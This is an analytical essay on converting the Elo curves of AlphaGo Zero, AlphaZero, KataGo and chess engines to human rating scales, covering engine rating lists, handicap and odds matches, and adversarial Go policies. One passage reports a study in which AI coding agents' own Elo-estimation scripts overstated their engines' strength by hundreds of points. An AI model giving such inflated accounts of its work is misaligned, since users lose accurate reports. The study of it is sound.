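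The anchor must play people with the same version, hardware and search budget it uses against the program. Silver reports Elo ratings at two seconds a move of 2,181 for AlphaGo with one graphics processor, 2,890 with eight and 3,168 with 280. Wang and colleagues found that, compared with no search, KataGo gained 325 points with 8 simulations a move and 1,762 with 512. These gains are probably inflated because they come from games among versions of one program, but even a third of 1,762 points is enough to separate a professional from the world champion.

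Two or more anchors are much better than one, because the distance between them can be checked against their human ranks without new human games. If the tournament puts two anchors 638 points apart and their human ranks put them 244 apart, neither can be trusted to within 400 points. Anchors both above and below the program are better still. Inflation makes the estimate from the lower anchor too high and the estimate from the upper anchor too low, so the program's true rating probably lies between them.

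KataGo's network without search comes close to meeting all of these conditions. It is roughly professional strength, has a search budget fixed at zero, takes little compute to run and has already played on a public server. A few hundred rated games under tournament conditions against professionals on Coulom's list would make it the kind of anchor that AlphaGo Zero's curve lacked.

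## Tying the chess and shogi curves to human players

Unlike the Go curves, which have a weak link to human players, the chess and shogi curves have no direct link. Each depends on a single outside program, Stockfish 8 for chess and Elmo for shogi. Silver and colleagues fixed both programs' ratings at "publicly available values" and estimated the checkpoints' ratings relative to them, using games played at one second a move.

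### What the anchors fix

The preprint does not name the lists those values came from. Its only citation at that point is the AlphaGo Zero paper, which could be the source of AlphaGo Lee's rating but not of a rating for a chess or shogi program.

The gap doesn't affect the comparison with Stockfish. Adding 200 points to Stockfish's rating would also raise every checkpoint's rating by 200 points, so AlphaZero's curve would still cross Stockfish's line at the same training step. But a line drawn at Magnus Carlsen's 2,840 would stay fixed, and the whole curve would move up or down relative to it.

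The Elo plots in DeepMind's papers have no line for human players. The reported four hours for chess and two for shogi are how long AlphaZero took to overtake the programs Stockfish and Elmo. In the preprint's abstract, DeepMind does claim "a superhuman level of play" within 24 hours. The argument for this is that IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997 and chess programs have improved ever since. Reading the chess curve as "superhuman in four hours" therefore assumes that Stockfish, at one second a move, was already stronger than the best human.

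### Where engine lists got their human level

The oldest tie between engine ratings and human players comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). Its FAQ explains that games among computers give only relative ratings, so the SSDF had computers play several hundred games against people in serious tournaments and used the results to set the level of its rating list. That level followed Swedish ratings, not FIDE ratings.

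The level needed repeated correction, always downward. A table on the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists cuts of 49 and 23 points in 1985, about 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988, 70 in 1989 and 100 in 2000, when the top programs' ratings looked too high compared with people's. The cuts total about 280 points.

The CCRL list began in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. CCRL's published testing conditions cover thinking time, memory, opening books and the number of games per pairing, but not games against people. CCRL also advises testers to avoid pairing programs more than about 400 points apart. The ratings of a program at 3,400 and one at 2,600 are therefore linked only through games involving programs rated in between.

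Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the chess program Komodo, has collected much of the human evidence in forum posts. In the thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* he lists four chess computers of the 1980s that each earned a US rating over 48 official tournament games with prize money. Their ratings ranged from 2,018 for the Novag Super Constellation to 2,325 for the Fidelity Mach III. He subtracts 100 points to get FIDE equivalents. A rating from 48 games has a standard error of up to 50 points.

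The later evidence comes from much shorter matches:

| Program | Games against people | Human rating this implies | CCRL rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior 5, 1998 | 9 against top players | 2,700 | at most 2,600, by Kaufman's extrapolation |
| Deep Fritz 10, 2006 | 4–2 against world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then about 2,750 | 2,870 | 2,830 |
| Rybka, about 2007 | 7–1 against grandmaster Joel Benjamin, near 2,600 | nearly 3,000 | not given |

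The number of games alone gives these estimates standard errors of roughly 75 to 120 points. The match conditions also favoured the human players. Benjamin had White in every game and earned as much for a draw as for a win. In *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019), Kaufman recalls that Kramnik had a copy of Fritz to practise against for months and could see its opening book during the games. The programs were therefore probably stronger than the scores suggest.

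By the time AlphaZero appeared, the newest match in this table was about ten years old. Kaufman also reports that Hikaru Nakamura scored one point in about 20 blitz games against Komodo, which played at full strength on a single processor thread. That puts Komodo about 510 Elo points above one of the world's best blitz players, or near 3,400 on FIDE's blitz scale. This is the most useful human result for judging Stockfish 8, because Komodo was a rival program from about the same period.

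Kaufman asked other programmers *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* and said he had "very limited data" himself. CEGT is another engine list. *The Stockfish ELO problem* describes a rating list, played at 40 moves in two hours, whose anchors include matches between people and the program Rebel, but those matches are also old.

### Why the same engine has two ratings

In *Real engine ELO*, De Billoëz (2026) noted that Stockfish 17.1 was rated near 3,800 on CCRL's blitz list and near 3,600 on its rapid list, and concluded that at least one figure must be wrong. John Kominek, another forum member, replied that both could be right, because the two lists come from separate pools with no games connecting them. Programs make more mistakes in faster games, so the better one wins more often and the rating gaps are wider than in slower games, where draws are more common.

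The 200 points therefore arise because a point is a different size on each list, not because Stockfish plays worse when it has longer to think. Carlsen's 2,840 can't be accurate on both lists, and neither list's makers have checked which is closer.

AlphaZero's chess curve has a related mismatch, since Stockfish's public rating probably came from slower games than the curve's. The mismatch is smaller than the time per move alone would indicate, because Stockfish ran on 64 threads in AlphaZero's tournament. CCRL's slower list allows 40 moves in 15 minutes on a particular Intel processor, or 22.5 seconds a move. Stockfish had one second a move in the tournament, which is 64 seconds of processor time across its threads. On the CCRL list, a single-threaded program gets 22.5 seconds of processor time a move and one using four threads gets 90. Parallel search wastes some of the work, but the one-second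 limit did not weaken Stockfish badly.

### Converting an engine rating into a human one

Several forum members have proposed rules for turning a CCRL rating into a FIDE rating. Kai Laskos, whose test of Leela against ordinary engines came up earlier, uses

FIDE = 0.70 × CCRL + 840

One conversion from CCRL to human ratings leaves 2,800 unchanged and shrinks every distance from it by 30%. *CCRL scaling versus human player* applies it to a program rated 2,300 on the blitz list, giving about 2,450. Kaufman accepts keeping 70% of the distance for the blitz list but prefers about 85% for the slower one. He also thinks that CCRL underrates programs near the top human level, so that one at 2,700 would earn a FIDE rating above 2,800. A member called nimh fitted a curve by comparing the quality of moves in human and engine games.

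Suppose that DeepMind's value for Stockfish was 3,400, roughly where the slower engine lists had it in 2017. The rules then give:

| Rule | Stockfish's human rating | Carlsen's expected score at 2,840 |
|---|---|---|
| CCRL rating taken literally | 3,400 | 4% |
| Kaufman, from 2,800 at CCRL 2,700, then 85% | 3,395 | 4% |
| Laskos | 3,220 | 10% |
| nimh's curve | 3,104 | 18% |

The estimates span almost 300 points, but each puts Stockfish well above the best human. Nimh's curve is the least favourable to Stockfish and the least credible. At the top of the curve, 100 CCRL points equal only 12 FIDE points, which Kaufman called absurd. At the bottom, two versions of the curve convert a CCRL rating of 1,500 to FIDE ratings of 2,080 and 624. Laskos thought the method was sound but the data were too few and too scattered to extrapolate from.

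The conversion is uncertain for weak programs. Chris Tatham reported in the FIDE–CCRL thread that his own program, rated 1,441 on the blitz list, had a rating of 2,000 to 2,100 on an internet chess server after several thousand games against people. Tatham, whose last official rating was 1,456, scored 28% against it, which implies a rating of about 1,620 at most for the program. Laskos's rule gives 1,849. A checkpoint from early in a training run could be rated as a beginner or a strong club player, depending on the conversion method.

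CCRL's own scale has changed too. Vanthoor (2024) noticed in *CCRL rating list* that many weaker programs had dropped by about 120 points while Stockfish seemed to have gained about 50. The ratings moved because CCRL had switched BayesElo from its default values for White's advantage and the frequency of draws to estimates from CCRL's own games, which stretched the scale. Conversion rules from before January 2024 therefore don't fit the present lists, and a reader who checks Stockfish 8's rating today may find a different number from the one DeepMind used.

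### How draws squeeze the chess scale

AlphaZero's 52-point lead over Stockfish in the 2018 match would have been 565 points if the draws had not counted.

If a share D of the games end in draws, a player who wins every other game scores 1 − D/2, so the largest lead the match can show is

d_max = 400 × log₁₀((2 − D) / D)

| AlphaZero's match | Wins–draws–losses | Lead | Largest lead at that draw rate |
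|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 2017, as White | 25–25–0 | 191 | 191 |
| Chess 2017, as Black | 3–47–0 | 21 | 21 |
| Chess 2017, total | 28–72–0 | 100 | 100 |
| Chess 2018 | 155–839–6 | 52 | 56 |
| Shogi 2017 | 90–2–8 | 402 | 798 |

AlphaZero came within four points of the largest possible lead in the 2018 chess match. A much stronger program could have increased the lead only by turning draws into wins, which is hard against an opponent as solid as Stockfish. Draws are rare in shogi, so a stronger program can win by a larger margin.

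Kominek found this ceiling in Stockfish. He had versions of the engine play themselves with increasing search budgets, and above a certain budget, different versions did not play each other. Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4,000 Elo, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3,600, although the newer versions are stronger. He traced this to starting positions in which the newer versions could always draw, however much their opponent searched.

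Draws also affect games with people. Kaufman says that the weaker player often aims for a drawish opening, and Kominek says that people, unlike engines, can and tend to play for a quick draw. Both habits would make a strong player's lead over other people look smaller than the same lead between engines. In two recent tests, Kaufman gave a grandmaster rated above 2,600 a huge time advantage against Komodo. When Komodo had no opening book, the grandmaster easily drew as White, but Komodo won both games from a fixed opening that players consider drawish. An engine's human rating therefore depends on its opening book as well as its search.

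### The 2017 match and the 2018 rerun

Critics disputed the conditions behind the 28–0 result of 2017. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected that a fixed minute per move left Stockfish's time management unused, that 64 threads was far more than its developers had properly tested, that 1 GB of hash memory (where a program stores positions it has already analysed) was too little for so many threads, and that the version was a year old. Others objected that Stockfish had no opening book. Chess programmers normally tune all these settings, so the match was a weak test of Stockfish's full strength.

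For the 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues gave each side three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in the championship it had won. Stockfish had 32 GB of hash memory, according to the supplement. The main opponent was still the 2016 champion, but AlphaZero also played the newest development version as of 13 January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won all of these matches, as well as one that started from the championship's opening positions.

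AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish fell from 100 points to 52, with standard errors of about 17 and 4 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Part of it may come from the openings. In 2017 AlphaZero also played 100 games from each of the 12 most popular human openings, and its 290 wins, 886 draws and 24 losses correspond to a lead of 78 points. The remaining fall suggests the critics were right about the conditions, though Silver and colleagues changed several at once and nobody can attribute the fall to any one of them.

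Critics still objected to the hardware, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, which Stockfish can't use. Silver and colleagues answered that each program ran on the hardware its makers had designed it for. A more persuasive answer is that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

The rerun did not change the training curve, and the 2018 chart again shows Stockfish at one second a move. The better match conditions are therefore evidence that the finished program was stronger than Stockfish, but not of when the curve crossed Stockfish's line. The dispute was about whether AlphaZero was better than Stockfish. The difference between a 52-point lead and a 100-point lead hardly matters for a comparison with people, because estimates of Stockfish's rating on the human scale differ by almost 300 points.

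### Shogi

The comparison with human players is less well supported for shogi than for chess. Professional shogi players have ranks and titles but no official Elo list like FIDE's, so there is no agreed human reference line for the shogi curve. The preprint's only comparison with human shogi players is its statement that the strongest programs "have only recently defeated human champions".

The best-known case is the shogi program Ponanza, which beat Amahiko Sato, then the Meijin titleholder, 2–0 in the spring of 2017. Elmo won the world computer shogi championship that May, and Ponanza's latest version came second. The official series of matches between professionals and programs ended with Sato's match, so Elmo never played in it.

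Two wins in two games are very little evidence of a rating, since they are compatible, at the 95% level, with a program 290 points weaker than Sato. If Elmo was somewhat stronger than Ponanza, it was probably stronger than the best humans, but no rating links Elmo to them and the margin is unknown.

The evidence that AlphaZero surpassed the best shogi professionals is stronger for the finished system than for the point, two hours into training, when its curve crossed Elmo's line. The finished AlphaZero's 91.2% win rate against Elmo in 2018 is a lead of about 400 points, and it still won 46% with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time. Even if Elmo had been 290 points below the best professional, the finished AlphaZero would have been about 110 above, assuming that its lead over Elmo carried over to people. At two hours, AlphaZero was only level with Elmo, so it too would have been below the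 best professional.

### Strength-limited Stockfish as a yardstick

A developer without access to rated people might instead use Stockfish, which has an option that limits it to a chosen Elo rating. With the option on, Stockfish considers several candidate moves at shallow depth and adds a random bias that sometimes makes it play a worse one. Its documentation ties the rating to CCRL's blitz list of engines, not to human ratings. A setting of 2,000 therefore means about 2,000 among engines, which Laskos's rule would convert to 2,240 among people.

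Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, played three of these settings against each other at 10 milliseconds a move:

| Match | Games | Higher setting's score | Gap in play | Nominal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,350 | 200 | 100% | at least 690 | 650 |
| 2,500 against 2,000 | 200 | 93.8% | 470 | 500 |
| 2,500 against 1,350 | 400 | 93.9% | 474 | 1,150 |

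The gaps between neighbouring settings are about as large as their labels imply. Together they put the top setting at least 1,160 points above the bottom one, but the direct match between those two gives a gap of only 474. The bottom setting won 18 games and drew 13 against the top one, although it lost every game to the middle one.

All 18 wins came by checkmate in long games, which averaged 155 half-moves. Flick and colleagues suspect the cause is the random move choice, which has more chances to ruin a game the longer it lasts, but they could not confirm this. They also warn that 10 milliseconds is very little time and that the results depend on the computer. A checkpoint's rating against the 1,350 setting alone could differ by hundreds of points from its rating against the 2,500 setting.

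AI coding agents have overestimated the Elo of chess engines they wrote. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had agents write 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. For 15 of the engines, the agent also wrote a script to estimate the engine's Elo. Acher and Jézéquel then rated the engines against five fixed reference programs, with two minutes per game plus one second per move. Eleven of the 15 estimates were 200 to 1,100 points too high. The largest overestimate was for an engine in assembly language, which was estimated at 2,481 but rated at 1,403.

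The agents typically played only 10 to 30 games per opponent, at 50 to 200 milliseconds a move, and often against the highest Stockfish settings. On Acher and Jézéquel's computer, Stockfish's 2,400 setting played at about 2,050 and its 2,600 setting at about 2,150, so a nominal gap of 200 points was really about 100. When Acher and Jézéquel repeated 11 of the agents' tests unchanged, nine gave nearly the same inflated figure and the average was still 348 points too high, so chance was not the main problem.

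Four scripts came within about 150 points. Two of them used several Stockfish levels with at least 100 games at each, which Acher and Jézéquel consider the most reliable remedy. One of these two agents tested its engine against Stockfish at 1,320, 1,500 and 1,700 and estimated its rating at 1,500. The reference programs gave 1,499, but a later fit that included games among the engines gave 1,315, so even this agreement depends on the choice of pool. The reference programs have engine ratings, not human ones, so the same caution applies to any claim that these engines play like a 1,500-rated person.

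### Ratings earned against people and against bots

A bot's rating on an online server may still need converting to a human scale, even though people play there too, because bots often play mostly other bots. In the thread *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, a member reports that the engine Zahak, rated 3,270 on CCRL, had a blitz rating of only about 2,400 on Lichess, a free chess website, where it ran on four processors. Another member asked the crucial question of how much of that rating came from games with people.

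Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind directly measured the difference between ratings earned against people and against bots in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They used ten million human games to train a 270-million-parameter neural network to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves, and had it play without search. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess. A second copy that played other bots reached 2,299, almost 600 points less.

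The network's aggressive style worked well against people, who often missed the flaw in an attack. Engines found the flaw, and in most of the network's losses to bots, a single tactical mistake decided the game. Its ratings against people and bots come from the same website and formula, so different scales can't explain the gap. Estimating its strength against people from its games with other programs would have given a rating about 600 points too low.

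## Checking the translation against people

AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaZero's ratings on a human scale are predictions about games against people, which neither program ever played. Researchers can still test such predictions on re-creations of the two programs, several of which have played strong people.

### Unbeaten records

Tian and colleagues report that an early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games in April 2018 against four professionals from the world's top 30, whom the team paid to play five games each. The program had 50 seconds a move on one graphics processor, enough for about 80,000 rollouts (simulated continuations), and could not think during its opponent's turn. The professionals had no time limit and earned a substantial bonus for a win. Most games lasted three to four hours, and one took more than six.

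A perfect record sets only a floor under the rating gap. If a program wins all n games, the lowest win rate that fits the record at the 95% level is

p = 0.025^(1/n)

because a program with a lower win rate would win all n games less than 2.5% of the time. The table applies this to five unbeaten records against professionals. Aju News reported the HanDol games and Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* the Golaxy game. The ELF OpenGo results against Taiwanese players come from a set of slides by Tian, Zitnick and colleagues, in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*.

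| Program | Opponents | Record | Lowest win rate | Lowest lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golaxy, 2018 | Ke Jie | 1–0 | 2.5% | −636 |
| HanDol, to January 2019 | five professionals, including Shin Jinseo | 5–0 | 48% | −15 |
| ELF OpenGo, 80,000 rollouts | four of the top 30 | 20–0 | 83% | 277 |
| ELF OpenGo, 2,000 rollouts | Taiwanese professionals | 27–0 | 87% | 334 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | top professionals, online | 60–0 | 94% | 480 |

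Golaxy's one win over Ke Jie is weak evidence of its strength, because a player rated 636 points below him would still win one game in 40. ELF OpenGo's 20 wins against four professionals are much stronger evidence. The slides give the professionals' ratings, which range from 3,466 for Choi Cheolhan to 3,590 for Kim Ji-seok and average 3,527. Adding 277 points, a cautious estimate of the program's lead, gives 3,804. Neither Ke Jie nor Park Junghwan had ever been rated above 3,665 by 2019, so the program was superhuman under those conditions.

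Those conditions included a very large search. ELF OpenGo trained with only 1,600 rollouts a move, and Wang and colleagues estimated that cutting the search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 lowered KataGo's rating by 834 points. The same loss would reduce the lower bound on ELF OpenGo's rating to about 2,970, the level of the top European professional. Its 27 wins at 2,000 rollouts suggest that its true rating was higher, but the slides don't include the Taiwanese players' names or ratings.

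Games against programs are much easier to run in large numbers, so they give more precise estimates. The same version of ELF OpenGo won 980 of 998 games against Leela Zero, a lead of about 700 Elo points with a standard error of about 40. The match conditions still need checking. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, first announced a 200–0 score against Leela Zero, then discovered that their setup had given Leela Zero too little time. The rerun ended 198–2.

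AlphaGo Master has the longest unbeaten record against people, and also the largest gap between the strength that record supports and the rating DeepMind published. Master's 60 wins put it at least 480 points above its average opponent. Its published rating of 4,858 is nearly 1,200 points above 3,665, a rating neither Ke Jie nor Park had exceeded by 2019. The remaining 700 points or so are based on games against other programs, mainly other versions of AlphaGo.

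The record of 60 straight wins fits both an 800-point lead, which would produce it 55% of the time, and a 1,200-point lead, which would produce it 94% of the time. Including AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie in May 2017 raises the lower bound on the lead only from 480 to 488 points. To confirm a 1,000-point lead through even games, a program would have to win about 1,170 in a row, and no group of top professionals is going to play that many.

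### Handicap stones

A handicap makes lopsided games informative again, because the number of stones that makes the contest even measures the gap.

Tencent's program FineArt gave professionals two stones in online games in January 2018. According to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*, it won 30 of 34, including a 77-move win over Ke Jie, who conceded that FineArt could give him two stones and still be his equal. A score of 88% means FineArt was still about 350 Elo points ahead after the handicap, with a 95% range from roughly 170 to 590.

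That November Li Qincheng, who had just won Tencent's tournament, beat FineArt after receiving a two-stone handicap. A participant in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) noticed that Li still seemed to be giving komi, the 7.5 points that White normally receives for moving second. Two stones are worth about 17 or 18 points, so komi cancels some 40% of that advantage. The term "two-stone game" can therefore refer to quite different handicaps, depending on whether Black gives komi.

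In May 2017, DeepMind stated that Master could give AlphaGo Lee a three-stone handicap. It later clarified that this figure came from games between its own programs and did not mean that Master could give a human professional three stones. This matters because Master learned by playing versions of itself, and a new version may be especially good at exploiting an old version's mistakes.

The best recent test was in Seoul in July 2026, when Shin Jinseo, the world number one, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the handicap and a time advantage were meant to make the chances roughly equal. Shin had five hours a game plus overtime at 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think on Shin's time, according to the newspaper 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

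Shin lost the first game heavily. He opened the second with a very long standard sequence in one corner, which used up much of the board while his lead was intact, and won by 4.5 points after 299 moves. He won the third by 11.5 points.

PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits Shin's two-stone handicap. Shin himself said that "it is impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point", according to Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. By subtracting Shin's winning margins from the handicap, the same article estimates that KataGo's advantage shrank from more than 18 points in the first game to about 7 in the third. That estimate is shaky, because a player who is ahead will often give up points to make the win safer.

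### Why stones and Elo points don't convert

Among amateurs, one rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone. But in the European tournament results described earlier, a rank was worth about 50 Elo points at 5 to 10 kyu and about 220 at 6 dan. Strong players waste less of a lead, so they win more games with the same head start.

The trend continues above human level. Shin began the third game 18.5 points ahead with a win probability of 99%, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. Such percentages usually come from a program and describe a game between two players of its own strength. At that level, two stones are therefore worth about 800 Elo points, or 400 each. DeepMind's figures give nearly the same rate. Master's published lead over AlphaGo Lee is 1,119 points, which is 373 per stone if the gap is three stones.

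Two stones are worth less than 800 points to Shin, because a human professional cannot protect a lead as well as KataGo could. If each stone is worth at least 200 points, roughly one rank among the strongest amateurs, and the two stones made the match about even, KataGo was about 400 to 800 points stronger than Shin at 20 seconds a move. This estimate is very uncertain because, on their own, Shin's two wins in three games are consistent with him being anything from a 390-point underdog to an 830-point favourite with his two stones.

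Even so, the match result fits poorly with DeepMind's scale. AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 is 1,322 points above the 3,863 that Shin had reached by 2024, and KataGo's author, David Wu, judged in 2020 that KataGo was probably the stronger of the two programs. If KataGo led Shin by 1,322 points and the stones were worth the full 800, it would still have been 522 points ahead, and Shin would have won two of three games less than 1% of the time. Either AlphaGo Zero's rating is too high on the human scale, or KataGo was weaker in Seoul than AlphaGo Zero because of its hardware and time limit. The first explanation fits what Silver and colleagues wrote about self-play bias in AlphaGo's earlier ratings, but it can't be the full explanation if the human list has drifted since 2017.

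Handicap games between programs do not solve the problem. In the Go forum thread *Humans vs. Alpha Go Zero*, Vargo matched an old Leela Zero network, which some players considered stronger than a low-ranked professional, against a recent KataGo. Given four stones, Leela Zero won 6–4. Another member, gennan, objected that Leela Zero was trained only on games with 7.5 points of komi and has known blind spots in handicap positions that professionals don't have. He recommended testing different versions of KataGo against each other, but that would bring back the problem of related players.

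### Odds games at chess

Chess players make uneven contests interesting by removing a piece from the stronger side. The Leela Chess Zero project runs several bots on Lichess that start without a knight, a rook or a queen. Its developers tuned the bots for such games, for example with a setting that steers them away from draws, so they differ from the version of Leela that plays other engines.

Hikaru Nakamura has played matches against three of them. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, gives the scores:

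| Leela's handicap | Speed | Score for Leela | Lead this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| a queen | bullet (about a minute a side) | drawn match | 0 |
| a rook | blitz (three minutes plus two seconds a move) | 9.5–4.5 | 130 |
| a knight | blitz | 14–2 | 338 |

These results give a lower bound on Leela's strength that doesn't depend on any engine rating list. A program that beats Nakamura 14–2 without one of its knights should do at least as well with both. Sixteen games is a small sample, but at the 95% level it puts Leela at least 80 Elo points ahead of him even when it starts a knight down. This is better evidence that programs of AlphaZero's type are superhuman at blitz than any conversion from CCRL to FIDE ratings. Nakamura was surprised that the extra material in the rook match helped him so little, though Leela's hardware had improved in the meantime.

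Bullet results do not generalise to slower chess. Leela drew its match with Nakamura at queen odds in bullet, but Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that the same handicap lowers its rapid rating to about 1,800 on Lichess's scale. At queen-for-knight odds, the estimate is 2,250. A human with time to think can keep the position simple and exchange pieces, while in bullet even a grandmaster blunders. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) therefore corrects each player's result for colour and time control before ranking it.

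Over-the-board games support the same conclusion. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event where Leela gave a knight each to the top-rated international master and a player rated 2,081, and beat both. Playing without both knights, it won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1,743. One of the draws was due to a computer crash, and counting it as a win raises the rating to 1,813. Three of the five opponents were 12 or 13 years old, an age at which ratings lag behind ability, so the report estimates that Leela would break even at these odds against established adults rated closer to 2,000.

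Online data have a different bias. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* groups results by the human player's rating and finds a spike at 1,400 to 1,499, caused by one user who had played more than a thousand games. Its author thinks the figures favour Leela because people who start winning move on to harder challenges while those who lose keep trying, and because many people copy the bot's fast pace. A rating estimated from such data is therefore probably too high, by an amount nobody has measured.

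### An online rank against an internal curve

A public server can place a program on the human scale without handicaps, because it matches each player with people of similar rank. This can be useful when the program's internal measure has no scale, as with QZero, a Go program from the Chinese company NetEase.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained QZero from random play for five months on seven GPUs, without search. Periodically, the latest network played earlier ones from a stored pool. For each stored network, they averaged the latest network's score over the last ten results, then summed these averages over the pool. The resulting curve is almost a straight line, which they take as a sign of steady improvement that was far from finished.

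The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total depends on the number of networks in the pool as well as on how well the latest one plays. If QZero had stopped improving, it would still score about half against each equally strong network added to the pool, and the total would keep growing. If it beat every predecessor almost every time, the total would rise at a constant rate whether each step added 20 Elo points or 200. An Elo fit over the same games would at least distinguish these cases.

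In games against people on an online Go platform with ranks from 18 kyu to 9 dan, QZero settled at 5 dan, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They put the best professionals at 3,600 to 3,800, so QZero is about 1,500 points short of superhuman. When they say it performs at a level comparable to AlphaGo, they mean AlphaGo's network without search, at about 2,200, not the system that beat Fan Hui.

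The estimate is uncertain because Liu and Wang do not name the platform or report how many games QZero played, and because the conversion from 5 dan to an Elo range has the same uncertainty as the conversions used for Pachi and GnuGo. QZero also always played its highest-valued move against people, but picked moves partly at random in the internal evaluation. Still, an error of a few hundred points would not change the conclusion, since the gap to the top is much larger.

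### Opponents trained to win

Every test so far used opponents who tried to play good Go. Wang and colleagues, whose four estimates of AlphaZero's human rating appeared earlier, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo by any means the rules allowed.

One of the opponents trained by Wang and colleagues won all 1,000 games against KataGo's latest network playing without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. They report a win rate above 97% at search settings that make KataGo superhuman. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the co-authors, studied the trained opponent's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without computer help during play.

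These opponents are not better Go players than Shin Jinseo. Human amateurs could beat an early one that defeated KataGo, even though KataGo beats those amateurs. Elo can't represent this cycle because it gives each player a single rating. A pool containing only KataGo and the opponent with the 1,000 wins would rate that opponent at least 970 points higher, and a pool that included people would give compromise ratings that fit none of the matches.

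*Adversarial policies in Go* lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable to the same attack as KataGo, so the 20–0 and 30–4 records above belong to programs that a well-prepared amateur might beat. This contradicts a commenter on the forum post *there are probably no superhuman go ais*, who thought that only KataGo had the weakness. The commenter also called the post's title misleading because the attackers had needed something like 7–14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. That objection is stronger, since finding the weakness took a great deal of computation, even if using it afterwards does not.

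Attempts to fix this weakness have only partly worked. *Beyond the Board* (2024), from the research group FAR AI, describes three. Two trained KataGo against attacks of this kind, and both stopped the original attack. The third used a different network design, which came close to superhuman strength at 32,768 visits a move but remained vulnerable to the original attack. The researchers then trained new opponents that beat all three defences, although each took more computing power than the attack on the unprotected KataGo. Wu said in a March 2026 interview that he had no systematic solution, but that adding examples to the training data mostly allows KataGo's search to find the right reply. Shin used no such attack in Seoul and won by ordinary strategy, but he needed a two-stone handicap.

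### What "superhuman" asserts

The human games support "superhuman" in the sense defined at the start, which concerns average results when both sides try to play well. ELF OpenGo established this for Go at 80,000 rollouts a move, and Leela's wins over Nakamura make it very likely for blitz chess. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the same methods, so the same claim is reasonable for their finished versions.

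The claim does not extend to the leads of 1,000 points or more on published charts, or to games against specially trained opponents. A developer who wants to claim only what the games show can report the opponents, time limits, search budget and score, as Tian and colleagues did. No team in these matches played a series of checkpoints from one training run against top professionals, so when a program passed the best humans still has to be estimated from its curve.

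## From training steps to hours and computing power

DeepMind's crossing times are the hours a program trained, on a particular number of chips, before its Elo curve passed a rival program's rating. AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours and AlphaGo Zero passed it after 36, but AlphaZero probably used about three times as much computing power. The hours therefore mean little without the number of chips. They also depend on the rival's rating, and an error in that rating would change some of the published times far more than others.

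### The published times

| Curve | Rival passed | Time | Training steps | Self-play games by then | Time per move on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours | about 350,000 | about 2.5 million | 0.4 seconds |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 300,000 | about 19 million | 1 second |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | 110,000 | about 4 million | 1 second |
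| AlphaZero, Go (2017 preprint) | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 165,000 | about 5 million | 1 second |
| AlphaZero, Go (2018 paper) | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 74,000 | about 15 million | 1 second |

The game counts and the step count for AlphaGo Zero are based on the assumption that each run kept a steady pace, which seems to be nearly true. The chess run took nine hours for 700,000 steps, and at that speed 300,000 steps take 3.9 hours.

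AlphaGo Zero's Elo curve passed AlphaGo Lee's rating after 36 hours of training, but its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee came after 72 hours. Silver and colleagues report no match between the 36-hour checkpoint and AlphaGo Lee.

The search budget affects the 36 hours too. AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 comes from a tournament at five seconds a move, 12.5 times as long as AlphaGo Zero's checkpoints had. Tian and colleagues measured a gain of about 200 points per doubling of search for ELF OpenGo, though self-play probably inflates that figure. At that rate, five seconds a move would have added about 730 points to the checkpoints' ratings, and the curve would have reached AlphaGo Lee's rating at least several hours sooner. At the same rate, AlphaZero's one second a move was worth about 260 points more than AlphaGo Zero's 0.4 seconds, so the 30 hours and the 36 hours don't measure quite the same thing.

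### Why Go went from 8 hours to 30

Silver and colleagues claimed superhuman play "within 24 hours" in the 2017 preprint, but the abstract of the 2018 paper does not include this claim. It would have been false for Go, where the crossing came at 30 hours.

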